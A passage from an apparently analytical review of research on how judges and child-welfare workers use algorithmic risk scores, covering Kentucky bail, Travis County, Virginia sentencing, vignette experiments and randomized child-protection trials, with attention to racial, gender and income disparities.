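In both versions, an 8-point statewide gap appears where there was none. Someone who saw only the last two rows couldn't tell the versions apart, but they call for different remedies. In the first version, the state would need to persuade city judges to follow the recommendation more often. In the second, it would need to find out why judges reject the recommendation more often for their Black defendants.

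Researchers can separate the two by comparing defendants who came before the same court or judge in the same period. Stevenson found that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the law. When she allowed each circuit court its own trend, she found no remaining change in racial disparities. Her results therefore resemble the first version.

Albright's 2019 analysis covered 383,080 bail decisions for men from July 2009 to June 2013. After the law took effect, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black men than for white men with the same risk level. Differences in charges and criminal records explained little of the new gap. Among low-risk men, most of the gap disappeared when Albright compared men who came before the same judge in the same month, but among moderate-risk men a gap remained. Albright suggested that judges might interpret the same label differently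 depending on the defendant's race. The "moderate" label covered scores from 6 to 13 points, which left judges plenty of room to guess how risky a defendant was.

Albright later compared the effects by race in 142,089 cases from March 2011 onward, this time including women and using the exact scores.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient bail before the law | 31% | 30% |
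| Effect of the recommendation | +17.5 points | +9.4 points |
| Margin of error | ±4 points | ±7 points |

In a direct test, the two effects differed by 8 points, with a margin of error of 7. Adding the effects to the earlier rates implies that, after the law, judges overrode the recommendation for about half of white defendants and six in ten Black defendants. The gap appeared among people with identical scores, but only where the scores were low enough for the recommendation. At higher scores, the two groups fared about equally before and after the law.

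Advising judges can also have a very different effect from replacing them. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points, so by this measure judges' discretion nearly tripled the gap.

Most of the difference in effects between races again arose because defendants had different judges. When Albright compared defendants who had the same judge, the difference shrank by three quarters, to about 2 points, and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error was probably still about 7 points, so this result does not establish that individual judges treated the races equally.

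The later result seems to conflict with the 2019 result, in which a gap remained at moderate risk. This may be because the later analysis combined low and moderate risk, which could dilute a gap in one category. It may also be because the data behind the 2019 result began before the formula changed in March 2011, so "moderate" did not mean quite the same thing throughout. The evidence for a difference between counties is therefore much stronger than the evidence for unequal treatment by the same judge, but such unequal treatment remains possible.

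Race may still play a part in a gap between counties. Albright found that when a judge's share of Black defendants was 10 points higher, the judge responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, under 5% of defendants were Black, while in a few the share was over 30%. Judges in the more mixed counties may have expected more criticism for releasing people. If so, race affected their decisions even though each of them treated Black and white defendants alike. A test that compares only defendants of the same judge would not detect this. A judge who had only Black defendants and rejected every recommendation would also pass it. But the pattern could also reflect differences between rural and urban courts, since the link with race was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural.

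*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website, attributes the disparities to the risk tools and suggests that the state might need to overhaul the algorithm. A better formula could reduce the 3.3 points that come from the scores, but it would do little about the rest, which arises after judges hear the recommendation. The article also suggests educating judges, which fits the evidence better.

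Kentucky has also tried automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offenses, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that this program reduced the total hours that arrested people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 points, and the rise of 0.7 points in new arrests was small enough to be due to chance. The program covered less serious cases than the 2011 recommendation did, so their effects are not directly comparable. Because no judge can override the automatic release, any racial gap would have to come from who gets arrested and who qualifies.

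### Travis County's overnight change

Travis County, which includes Austin, had no research-based risk score until January 14, 2013. From that day, staff scored more than three quarters of the people booked into its jail. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) uses this sudden start to estimate the score's effects.

The county chose a tool from Ohio, the ORAS-PAT, which scores people on age, missed court dates, past time in jail, employment, housing stability and drug abuse. A pretrial officer interviewed the arrested person, added up the points and often recommended release or detention. If the officer recommended release, the recommendation went to a judge, who could release the person without requiring money, set a financial bond or refuse release. People with a financial bond could pay it themselves or pay a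 bondsman part of it.

The researchers use a regression discontinuity based on booking dates. They fit one trend line to the people booked before January 14 and another to those booked afterward, then measure the jump between the lines on that day. People booked on January 12 should be much like people booked on January 15, except that most of the second group had scores. The county had not publicized the exact date, so nobody could easily have timed an arrest around it.

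The data in the 2018 version of the paper by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers cover cases that ended between 2011 and 2015. About three quarters of the defendants were white, 76% were men and 51% were indigent, meaning they had low incomes, relied on certain public benefits or lived in a public mental health facility. The table shows the 2018 estimates, which vary with the shape of the trend lines and the number of days included.

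| Outcome | Estimated effect of the policy |
|---|---|
| Release without a financial bond | +3 to +5 points |
| More than two days in jail before the case ended | −3 to −4 points |
| New nonviolent arrest before trial | About +1 point, mostly not significant |
| New violent arrest before trial | −0.1 to −0.4 points, not significant |

The published version reports two main effects relative to earlier rates: release without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and detention fell by 8.5%, or roughly 4 and 3 percentage points. These averages include people who received no score. If the policy affected only the 80% or so who received one, its effect on them was about a quarter larger.

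The estimate is too uncertain to establish that nonviolent arrests rose at all, but even a small rise would matter more than its size suggests. If 3 more people in every 100 avoid detention and there is 1 more arrest, that is one new arrest for every three people kept out of jail. The evidence on violent crime is firmer and rules out more than a tiny increase.

To check that the main results were not a fluke, the analysis was repeated for 910 earlier dates on which nothing had changed. For release without a financial bond, only 2% of these false starting dates produced an effect as large as the real one. For detention, about 4% did. The design's weakness is that it cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of anything else that began at the same time. Judges and pretrial staff were trained on the tool around then, and the training itself may have encouraged them to release more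 people.

Neither effect lasted beyond two months. Sloan and colleagues suggest that judges may have paid attention to the scores while they were new and then lost interest. A design based on dates is least reliable for these later months, because more changes unrelated to the scores can affect the comparison further from January 14. The fading resembles what Stevenson found in Kentucky, although the change in bail lasted longer there. A study that covered only the first weeks in either place would have overestimated the lasting benefit.

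### Poor defendants in Travis County

The county introduced the score partly to help people who couldn't afford bail. In the 2018 version of the study, the effects on both release and detention were two to three times as large for indigent defendants as for others. The average effect on release was 4 points, which implies about 6 points for indigent defendants and 2 or 3 for everyone else. Any rise in nonviolent arrests seemed concentrated among indigent defendants, while violent arrests did not rise in either group.

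Sloan and colleagues conclude that poor defendants probably drove the results, but they could not rule out equal effects on poor and non-poor defendants. The larger estimated effect on poor defendants is still notable because the tool considers employment and housing, which might have been expected to count against them. The effect may have been larger because judges had required money from more poor defendants before the tool was introduced, which left more room for change.

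The Kentucky distinction applies to this gap too. With only one county, differences between counties can't explain the gap, but differences between courts could. If the judges who saw the most indigent defendants also followed the scores most closely, poor people would gain more even if every judge treated rich and poor alike. Sloan and colleagues adjusted for each court's usual leniency, but courts with the same usual leniency may respond differently to a new score. Settling whether this explains the gap would require estimating a separate response for each court, as Albright did for judges in Kentucky.

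### The missing results for women

The 2018 version of the Travis County study reports no separate effects by race or gender, and the abstract of the 2025 version mentions neither. The researchers used both traits only to adjust their estimates and to check that the people booked before and after January 14 were alike. In Kentucky, Stevenson's main findings on disparities concern race. Albright's 2019 analysis left women out, and the later work includes them but only adjusts for gender. None of these results shows whether judges overrode the recommendation more often for men than for women, or whether the racial gap was the same among women as among men.

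Kentucky probably has enough data to answer the first question. If women made up a fifth of Albright's 142,089 cases, they would number about 28,000, more than the 22,662 Black defendants whose results Albright could estimate separately. The racial gap among women would be harder to measure, because the margin of error on the racial difference was already 7 points with both sexes combined.

The Travis County study covers roughly 138,000 defendants, but only a small share of them are useful for measuring the effect on women. About 75 defendants were booked each day, of whom about 18 were women. The effect lasted only two months, so the most informative comparison is between the roughly 1,100 women booked in the two months before the change and the 1,100 booked in the two months after. Even a simple comparison of these groups has a margin of error of 4 percentage points, as large as the average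 effect on release. If a quarter of the women were non-white, as among defendants overall, the margin for non-white women would be about 8 points. Estimating trend lines as well, as the study's design requires, would widen both margins.

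## Virginia's sentencing score: what judges did with the advice

Judges in Kentucky and Travis County often rejected the advice they received, but the research there reveals little about why. Virginia offers better evidence, although its score guides sentencing after a conviction rather than release before trial. Since 2002, judges across the state have received a risk score with a recommendation they are free to decline, and the courts send the state a record of each sentence. Using these records, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges were more lenient toward young defendants, and somewhat more lenient toward women, than toward others with the same score. They found no detectable effect of the score on racial disparities statewide, but in the courts where it seemed most influential, sentences for Black defendants rose relative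 to those for white defendants.

### Who got the recommendation

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, the legislature also set a goal of moving 25% of nonviolent offenders to alternatives to prison. The statute, reproduced by FindLaw, required the state's sentencing commission to build a risk score from "a study of Virginia felons". The commission began testing a first version in six court circuits in December 1997 and introduced a revised version statewide on July 1, 2002.

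The score predicted whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. It covered people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses whom the state's sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison, but not those with a violent felony on their record. Points depended on the offense, criminal history, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more earlier incarcerations.

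*Offender Risk Assessment in Virginia* (Ostrom, Kleiman and colleagues, 2002) evaluated the pilot version, which recommended an alternative to incarceration for anyone with nine points or fewer. An unemployed, unmarried man under 20 started with nine, so he lost the recommendation if he scored one more point. Judges and probation officers knew that such men often reoffended, but thought they needed services the most. The commission kept these factors and left judges to make exceptions. It excluded race, a strong predictor, because it saw race "as a proxy for social and economic disadvantage", but the same objection applies to unemployment, which it kept.

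The commission set the cutoff to select the 25% of defendants with the lowest risk, but about a third of those scored in the first two years fell below it. For these defendants, staff ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The alternative could be probation, treatment or, for someone facing prison, a shorter stay in a local jail. A judge who ignored the recommendation and followed the ordinary guidelines still counted as complying with them.

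### Sentences moved, but crime did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac compared people just above the cutoff with people just below it. They also compared how sentences changed after July 2002 for eligible defendants and for those whose offense or record made them ineligible, then checked whether the difference between those changes varied by age or race. The table gives the results, with margins of error in brackets.

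| | Incarceration | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the cutoff, compared with just below | +6 points (±5) | +23% (±14) |
| Effect on all eligible defendants | 0 points (±2) | +3% (±4) |
| Effect on under-23s, relative to older defendants | +4 points (±3) | +12% (±10) |
| Effect on Black defendants, relative to white | −1 point (±3) | +3% (±9) |
| The same, in the most responsive courts | +4 points (±4) | +17% (±13) |

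The first row shows that the recommendation influenced sentences. Nearly nine in ten convictions came from guilty pleas, often with a negotiated sentence, so some of this influence was on prosecutors. The second row shows that the recommendation did not achieve its purpose of reducing overall incarceration. The form only ever recommended leniency, but judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason for a harsher sentence. Relative to defendants with middling predicted scores, sentences fell by about 7% for the least risky fifth and rose by about 10% for the riskiest fifth.

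Virginia's separate score for sex offenders had the opposite design, since it only authorized longer sentences for people with high scores. Its effect was also unintended, as average sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame for being lenient, the same explanation Albright offered for Kentucky.

The share of eligible defendants with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about 1 percentage point, even though moving jail time from low-risk to high-risk people should reduce crime. The increase disappeared in some versions of the analysis. Jail did prevent crime in these data. People just above the cutoff were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years.

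One reason for the lack of a benefit is that sentences changed little. Among 1,000 defendants with an average sentence of 10 months, the riskiest 200 would each serve an extra month, or about 17 years in total, and the least risky 200 would serve about 12 fewer years in total. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that a year of incarceration prevents a new felony charge during that year for about 27% of high-scoring people and 14% of low-scoring people. At those rates, the changes would spare about 3 people in 1,000 a new charge. The study's margin of error is about 15 in 1,000, too large to detect an effect of that size, so the result is weak evidence against the score.

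The score was not a strong predictor, however. In the appendix to the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) put its AUC at 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Their own machine-learning model, which used more information, including race, reached only 0.59.

Judges also followed the advice less over time, as they had in Kentucky and Travis County. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years. Judges gave low-scoring defendants an alternative in 45% to 50% of cases early on and 35% to 40% later. The state has since replaced the score with two new ones, for drug offenses and for larceny and fraud. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), judges gave an alternative to 49% of the people for whom the scores recommended one in the 2025 fiscal year. The commission's headline figure for these cases, 88% agreement with the guidelines,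 doesn't show how often judges followed that recommendation, because giving the alternative and not giving it can both count as agreement.

### Leniency toward young defendants and women

In the first two years, judges followed 44% of recommendations for an alternative. They also gave an alternative to 16% of the people above the cutoff. To see who benefited, Stevenson and Doleac compared people with the same risk score and the same guideline-recommended sentence.

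Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to get an alternative, whichever side of the cutoff they were on, and women were about 4 points more likely than men. The 2023 appendix compares sentence lengths among defendants with the same judge, score and recommended sentence. Sentences were about 23% shorter for young defendants, 12% shorter for women and 12% longer for Black defendants than for others.

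The result for women is striking because the score already included gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel observed that some judges discount women's COMPAS scores, which makes sense when a score overstates women's risk. In Virginia, men received extra points, so a woman with the same score as a man had more points from other factors, such as her record. If the points were weighted correctly, she posed the same risk, and judges would need another reason to discount her score further. Stevenson and Doleac suggest one possible reason, that judges hesitate to separate women from their children.

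These figures compare how judges treated women and men with equal scores. They don't show whether the score changed that treatment, because judges may have been just as lenient toward women before 2002. Stevenson and Doleac do not estimate the score's effect on women, although they probably had enough data to do so. Women made up 24% of eligible defendants and people under 23 made up 27%, so the margin of error for women should have been only a little wider than the 3 points for the younger group. The study also doesn't separate Black women from white women.

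Poor records are part of the difficulty. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's data included neither race nor gender, so the researchers had to find both by matching cases to court records. The commission now asks for both, but its *VCSC Newsletter Spring 2022* (2022) reported that 45% of that fiscal year's forms lacked the defendant's gender and 35% lacked race.

### Race in the state and in the most responsive courts

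The score favored white defendants. When the guidelines recommended prison, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score below the cutoff than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. The four factors that contributed most to the racial gap in scores were earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status. Gender contributed because a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants were men. Including gender can therefore widen a score's racial gap even as it makes the score more accurate for women.

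The statewide racial gap in sentences nevertheless showed no clear change. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to judges already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so a score that also disadvantaged them added little. Their margin of error allows for a relative increase of 12% in Black defendants' sentences.

Among the judges whose sentences jumped most at the cutoff, a sign that they paid attention to the score, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges more often made exceptions for white defendants with high scores.

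Stevenson and Doleac call this result a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it. They defined "most responsive" in six ways, and the increase in relative sentence length was statistically significant under five of them. The increase in incarceration was weaker, at 1 to 4 points. Judges who respond to scores may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. If the racial gap grew by 17% in somewhat under half of the cases but by 3% statewide, it must have narrowed by roughly 7% in the other courts. There is no obvious reason why ignoring a score would narrow the gap, so chance may have exaggerated the difference between the two groups of courts.

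### If judges had always followed the score

Stevenson and Doleac simulated sentences under full compliance with the advice to see what judges' discretion changed. In the 2019 version, simulated incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points for Black defendants relative to white defendants, and by about 15 points for defendants under 23 relative to older ones. In the 2023 appendix, they try several definitions of compliance. The table compares incarceration rates under three of them with the actual rates, in percentage points.

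| | All eligible defendants | Black, relative to white | Under 23, relative to older |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges did | +1 | −1 | +4 |
| Rule 1: no incarceration below the cutoff | −19 | +3 | +12 |
| Rule 2: as rule 1, but a year in jail if the guidelines recommended prison | −7 | 0 | +8 |
| Rule 3: as rule 1, with an average sentence for similar people above the cutoff | −7 | +1 | +16 |

The racial results are all within their margins of error (3 to 4 points), so full compliance might have widened the racial gap slightly or left it unchanged. The effect on age is large under every rule. Before the score, about 73% of eligible defendants under 23 went to jail or prison, compared with about 81% of older ones. Rule 1 would have reversed that difference.

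Incarceration of young people can rise relative to that of older defendants even when fewer young people go to jail. Under rule 1, incarceration would fall by about 11 percentage points for under-23s and 23 points for older defendants. Under rule 3, it would rise by about 4 points for the young. But rule 3 exaggerates incarceration, because averaging a prison term with probation still gives some time behind bars, so almost nobody above the cutoff gets probation. The published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), describes the tradeoff as less incarceration overall but longer sentences for youth.

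### When a departure from the score is not an error

Judges who are lenient with young people with high risk scores may be bad at predicting who will reoffend, or they may be weighing something besides risk. American law has long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and many grow out of crime. Every state has a separate justice system for minors. A judge could know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still consider prison the wrong punishment.

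The weights used earlier for false positives and false negatives show how an evaluator could misread this judge. Suppose 100 young people and 100 older people each have a 60% chance of reoffending if spared jail. Sparing either group produces 60 false negatives, and jailing it produces 40 false positives. If both errors are equally bad, the judge should jail everyone. But if the judge considers needless incarceration twice as harmful for a young person, jailing the young group does 2 × 40 = 80 units of harm, while sparing it does 60. The judge therefore spares the young group and jails the older one, despite correctly predicting that both have the same risk. An evaluator who gives all errors equal weight would report 20 unnecessary errors among the young.

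The same misreading could inflate estimates of what algorithms can achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues' simulated algorithm outperformed New York judges, but some of its advantage may have come from jailing young people whom the judges had deliberately released. Although bail law gives judges less room for mercy than sentencing law does, Stevenson and Doleac expect the reluctance to jail young people to influence both kinds of decision.

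A judge's mercy can also look like gender bias under principal fairness, even when the judge ignores gender. For example, a judge who never jails anyone raising small children alone would jail safe women less often than safe men if more of the women are single parents. Court data rarely include family responsibilities, so researchers could seldom adjust for them.

Stevenson and Doleac offer some evidence that the leniency toward young people was mercy. If judges had been correcting the score's mistakes, they should have favored people whom a better-informed model rated as less risky. The researchers built such a model and found no sign of this. Adjusting for its predictions also left the leniency toward young people almost unchanged. But judges who simply underestimated young people's risk would have produced the same pattern. Judges' stated reasons could help distinguish the two explanations,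 but Ostrom and colleagues found that judges in the pilot gave no reason in nearly two thirds of the cases where they rejected a recommended alternative.

### The case against discretion

Critics of discretion answer that judges who are free to show mercy are also free to favor one race. The calculation that justifies sparing the young can be applied to any group. A judge who spares white defendants at 60% risk and jails Black defendants at the same risk acts as if needless incarceration were twice as harmful for white people. Sentencing records can't be used to distinguish this judge from one who spares the young. The difference is that many people would publicly defend leniency toward the young, while hardly anyone would defend a racial preference.

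Some evidence supports the critics' view. Among defendants above the cutoff, Black defendants were about 3 percentage points less likely to get an alternative than white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. In Kentucky, Albright traced most of a similar gap to differences between judges. Virginia's 12% difference in sentence length is harder to explain by differences between judges, since it appears among defendants sentenced by the same judge. It could still reflect details of the offense or plea bargain that the data omit.

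But removing judges' discretion would not clearly have helped Black defendants, because the score had its own racial gap and the simulations found no reliable reduction in disparity. A less drastic option is to build accepted reasons for leniency into the score, for example by adding fewer risk points for being young. The score would be less accurate, but judges would have fewer good reasons to depart from it, and the remaining departures would be easier to check for bias.

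## Randomized tests outside the courtroom: hypothetical defendants and child-protection cases

In Virginia, Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same judge and score, but details missing from the records might explain the difference. An experimenter can rule out that explanation by giving people the same case and changing only the defendant's race, gender or class, and whether a score appears. Two well-known experiments with written cases suggest that a score can make people harsher toward poor defendants and raise their estimates of risk more for Black defendants, but the participants' answers did not affect any real defendant. In two randomized child-protection trials, where decisions had real consequences, researchers found no sign that a score widened racial gaps, though one trial included few Black children.

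### What a fixed case can show

The simplest experiment uses four versions of one case. The defendant belongs to group A in two versions and to group B in the other two, and one version in each pair includes a score. The charge, record and score are the same for both groups, so differences in defendants' records can't explain the result. The researcher also chooses how often each group appears. Non-white women made up 8% of the first-year cases in Dane County, but they could be the defendants in half the versions of an experiment.

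The design captures only one of the ways advice can affect groups differently. Because the defendants have identical scores, it can't detect a gap that widens only because one group has more high scores. So even a precise finding of no difference can't show that a real court's racial gap would stay the same if judges received the advice.

### A laborer and a computer technician

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) ran a test of this kind with 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each judge read one version of a case about a man convicted of a drug offense and chose probation, jail or prison. The man was either a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Half the versions included a risk assessment, which was the same for both men. The table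 uses the incarceration rates quoted in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

| Sent to jail or prison | Without risk assessment | With risk assessment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer defendant | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Richer defendant | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |
| Poorer minus richer | −13.7 points | +16.8 points | +30.5 points |

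The risk assessment had almost no effect on average, but it reversed which defendant the judges treated more harshly. If equal numbers of judges read each version, the 30-point swing has a margin of error of about 21 points, so its direction is fairly certain but its size is not.

Skeem and colleagues think the reversal happened because sentencing involves both blame and risk. Judges may have seen the laborer's poverty as a partial excuse for the crime when they had no risk assessment, but as a sign that he would offend again when they had one. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had tentatively expected no reversal, so they need a new experiment to test it.

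The participants were real judges, which makes this the most relevant of the experiments with written cases. However, the researchers chose a case in which either probation or incarceration would be reasonable. If one real case in five leaves that much room for either sentence, and the score has no effect on the gap in the others, a 30-point change in the gap would average 6 points across all cases. Skeem and colleagues also expect weaker effects in a courtroom, where judges have more information and meet the people involved.

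The result may apply even less well to bail decisions. At a first appearance the defendant hasn't been convicted, so a judge has less reason to think about blame, and there is less leniency for a score to undo. In Travis County, where staff scored people before trial, the estimated increase in releases was larger for indigent defendants than for others.

The experiment varied the defendant's class but not race or gender, so its result can't be used as evidence about race. Gilbert, Guinn and Reppucci, in *Intersection of race and socio-economic status on criminal judgments*, varied both the race and the class of a juvenile defendant in two experiments with 1,074 participants. Participants blamed white juveniles more when they had high status, but blamed Black juveniles less. In the class experiment, judges who saw no risk assessment were harsher toward the richer man, which matches the pattern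 only for white juveniles. A score might therefore affect a poor Black defendant differently from a poor white one.

### The same risk label for a Black or white teenager

McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, asked 309 people who worked on juvenile cases about Michael, a hypothetical 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The study varied whether Michael was Black or white and whether his risk level was low, moderate, high or very high. Participants estimated the chance that he would reoffend within a year and said how likely they were to order or recommend placing him away from home.

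The researchers expected race to change how people used the risk level, but they found no significant evidence that it did. Participants gave higher estimates when the risk level was higher, and those who gave higher estimates were more inclined to choose placement. The risk level itself had no significant direct relationship with placement, which suggests that people relied on their own idea of what "high risk" means.

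This is limited reassurance about judges. About 15% of the participants were judges or magistrates, roughly six for each of the eight versions. The researchers also excluded 221 people who failed attention checks, such as a question about Michael's race. People who had read about a Black Michael failed that question more often, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups were alike. Because every version included a risk level, the experiment can't show whether adding one changes the racial gap.

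### Lay people judging real defendants

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) compared predictions made with and without a score, but their participants were members of the public. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested if released before trial. The profiles gave race, gender, age, the type of offense and the defendant's record. A randomly chosen group also saw a score that the researchers had built without using race or gender.

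The 500 profiles described real people arrested for felonies in large US counties between 1990 and 2009. All had been released, so the researchers knew what each did afterward and could pay participants more for better predictions. Using only released people avoids the selective labels problem within the experiment but leaves out those whom judges had kept in jail.

Because both groups of participants judged the same defendants, Green and Chen could measure the score's influence on the predictions about each one:

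influence = (t − c) / (r − c),

where t is the average prediction with the score, c is the average prediction without it, and r is the score. Suppose people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40%, the score is 50%, and people who see it answer 46% on average. The influence is then 6/10 = 0.6. A value of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. The average was 0.61.

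| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was below the unaided prediction | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Influence when the score was above it | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Average decrease when the score was below | 14 points | 14 points |
| Average increase when the score was above | 7.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Participants predicted more risk than the score | 30% | 22% |
| Participants predicted less risk than the score | 29% | 37% |

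Scores that pointed to higher risk had more influence on predictions about Black defendants than about white defendants, by 0.14 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.25), while scores that pointed to lower risk had the same effect for both races. Green and Chen had predicted a racial difference before the experiment, so they did not just pick out a pattern afterward. They had also predicted that people would lower their estimates more for white defendants, but the influence measure did not support that.

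The paper describes the influence as 25.9% stronger for Black defendants, but the average increases in predictions differed by only 1.2 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076). Participants answered in steps of 10%, so a difference this size would arise if about one in eight chose the next step up for a Black defendant but not for a white one. That difference would change a jail decision only for defendants already near a judge's cutoff.

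The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence about the score's effect because they describe only people who saw the score. Without it, their predictions might have differed from the score even more. When Green and Chen adjusted for defendants' records, race had no significant relationship with departures from the score. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score already included that history, so participants were counting it twice.

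The score also made predictions more accurate, by a similar amount for both races. If a prediction above 50% counts as positive, the overall false positive rate was 17.7% without the score and 14.8% with it. The score alone would have had a rate of 10.1%. With the score, the rate was still higher for Black defendants (18.3%) than for white defendants (9.0%).

Judges might show a smaller or a larger racial difference than the participants did. Participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment, whereas judges in Kentucky and Virginia rejected more than half of lenient recommendations. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical score could predict better than they could. If judges pay less attention to scores, a racial difference in that attention will matter less. But the participants saw race only as a word in a profile, and Green and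 Chen suggest that the bias could be stronger when a judge sees the person.

The profiles included gender, but the paper compares only Black and white defendants, so it can't show whether participants discounted high scores for women, as some judges do.

### Changing what people care about

Participants in that experiment predicted conduct but did not decide what to do about it. A score might change a judge's decision even if it doesn't change the judge's prediction. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, raised the possibility that scores make people focus on reducing risk at the expense of other values. According to NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk about their experiments on pretrial release and lending, participants became more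 averse to risk when they saw scores.

Such a shift can widen a gap even if nobody's predictions change. Suppose a judge normally jails people whose risk is above 50%, but lowers the cutoff to 40% when shown a risk score. If 15 of every 100 people in group A and 5 of every 100 in group B have a risk between 40% and 50%, the gap in jailing grows by 10 points. A court that tested only whether the score improved judges' predictions would miss this effect. Skeem and colleagues' explanation also involves judges giving more weight to risk.

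### Child-protection supervisors in Northampton County

Child-protection staff decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect and sometimes whether to remove a child from home. Like judges, they can make mistakes in either direction, leaving a child in danger or breaking up a family for no good reason.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026) tested the effect of giving supervisors a risk score alongside the usual case records, in a randomized trial with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Baron told StateScoop that a high score means the child is very likely to be removed from home within two years (*Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*). The score was meant to draw attention to a family, but "not in any prescriptive way".

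Foster-care placements and services increased for children at the highest predicted risk and changed little for others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

The fall in later reports is encouraging but has more than one possible cause. A child in foster care is no longer at home, so neighbors and teachers have less reason to report the parents, just as a jailed defendant has no opportunity to miss court. The score also predicts the agency's own decisions, so if high scores lead staff to remove more children, it will look more accurate in later records even if it identifies no additional danger. More placements are also not always good for children. StateScoop cites a United Nations report which argues that many neglect allegations, the grounds for over 75% of removals in the US, reflect poverty.

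The racial result is more reassuring if it is precise. If a fifth of the referrals concerned Black children and 10% of children in each group were placed in foster care, the margin of error on the change in the racial gap would be about 4 percentage points. The trial would then fail to detect a real 4-point increase about half the time. It would be able to rule out a large increase, but not a smaller one that would still matter to many families.

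*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) suggests why decisions changed mainly at the highest scores. In transcripts of their discussions, caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. They were unlikely to change a decision to match a score, often because they thought the algorithm relied too much on the past. If judges respond the same way, the effect of advice on a group will depend mainly on what share of its members get extreme scores. The first-year results in Dane County partly fit this, since signature bonds changed most at the highest new-crime score.

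### Race, gender and income in a Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) examined disparities in more detail, in a trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Children kept their original assignment if someone reported the family again.

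The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which depend less on the agency's own behavior than later reports do. Their main measure combined six kinds of visits, such as those for injuries or exposure to drugs. It was slightly but significantly lower when teams could see the score. Injury admissions fell by 21%, although that result was less certain (p = 0.068). The total number of investigations did not change, so the improvement seems to have come from choosing different families to investigate.

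Without the score, girls, Hispanic children and children from low-income families had significantly worse results on the harm measure than other children. Black children also had worse results, but the estimate of that gap was imprecise. With the score, the estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to a problem with a software command.

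Grimon and Mills also asked what someone with no prior opinion should conclude, treating all changes in a gap, from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase, as equally likely. On that assumption, the data mostly rule out wider gaps by gender, ethnicity and income. Someone who already thought large changes unlikely would be less sure that the gaps had narrowed.

The evidence on race is weaker, because only about 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams investigated Black children nearly twice as often as other children with similar scores. Access to the score reduced investigations of Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, mostly among those with low scores. With about 85 Black children in each half of the trial, the margin of error is roughly 15 points, so chance could explain the fall. A larger but non-randomized study, Rittenhouse (2026), found that a similar tool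 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals.

The Colorado teams had advantages that many judges lack. They discussed each family until they agreed, and the score seemed to reduce disparities more in larger teams. They also had important information that the algorithm did not use, especially the new allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, similar to the result for false positives in Dane County. But the teams could investigate only some families, so more attention to one usually meant less for another. A judge has no such limit and can respond to advice by becoming stricter with everyone.

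The gender results also concern a different kind of disparity, in the health of girls who may be victims rather than in decisions about women accused of crimes.

### From a written case to a hearing

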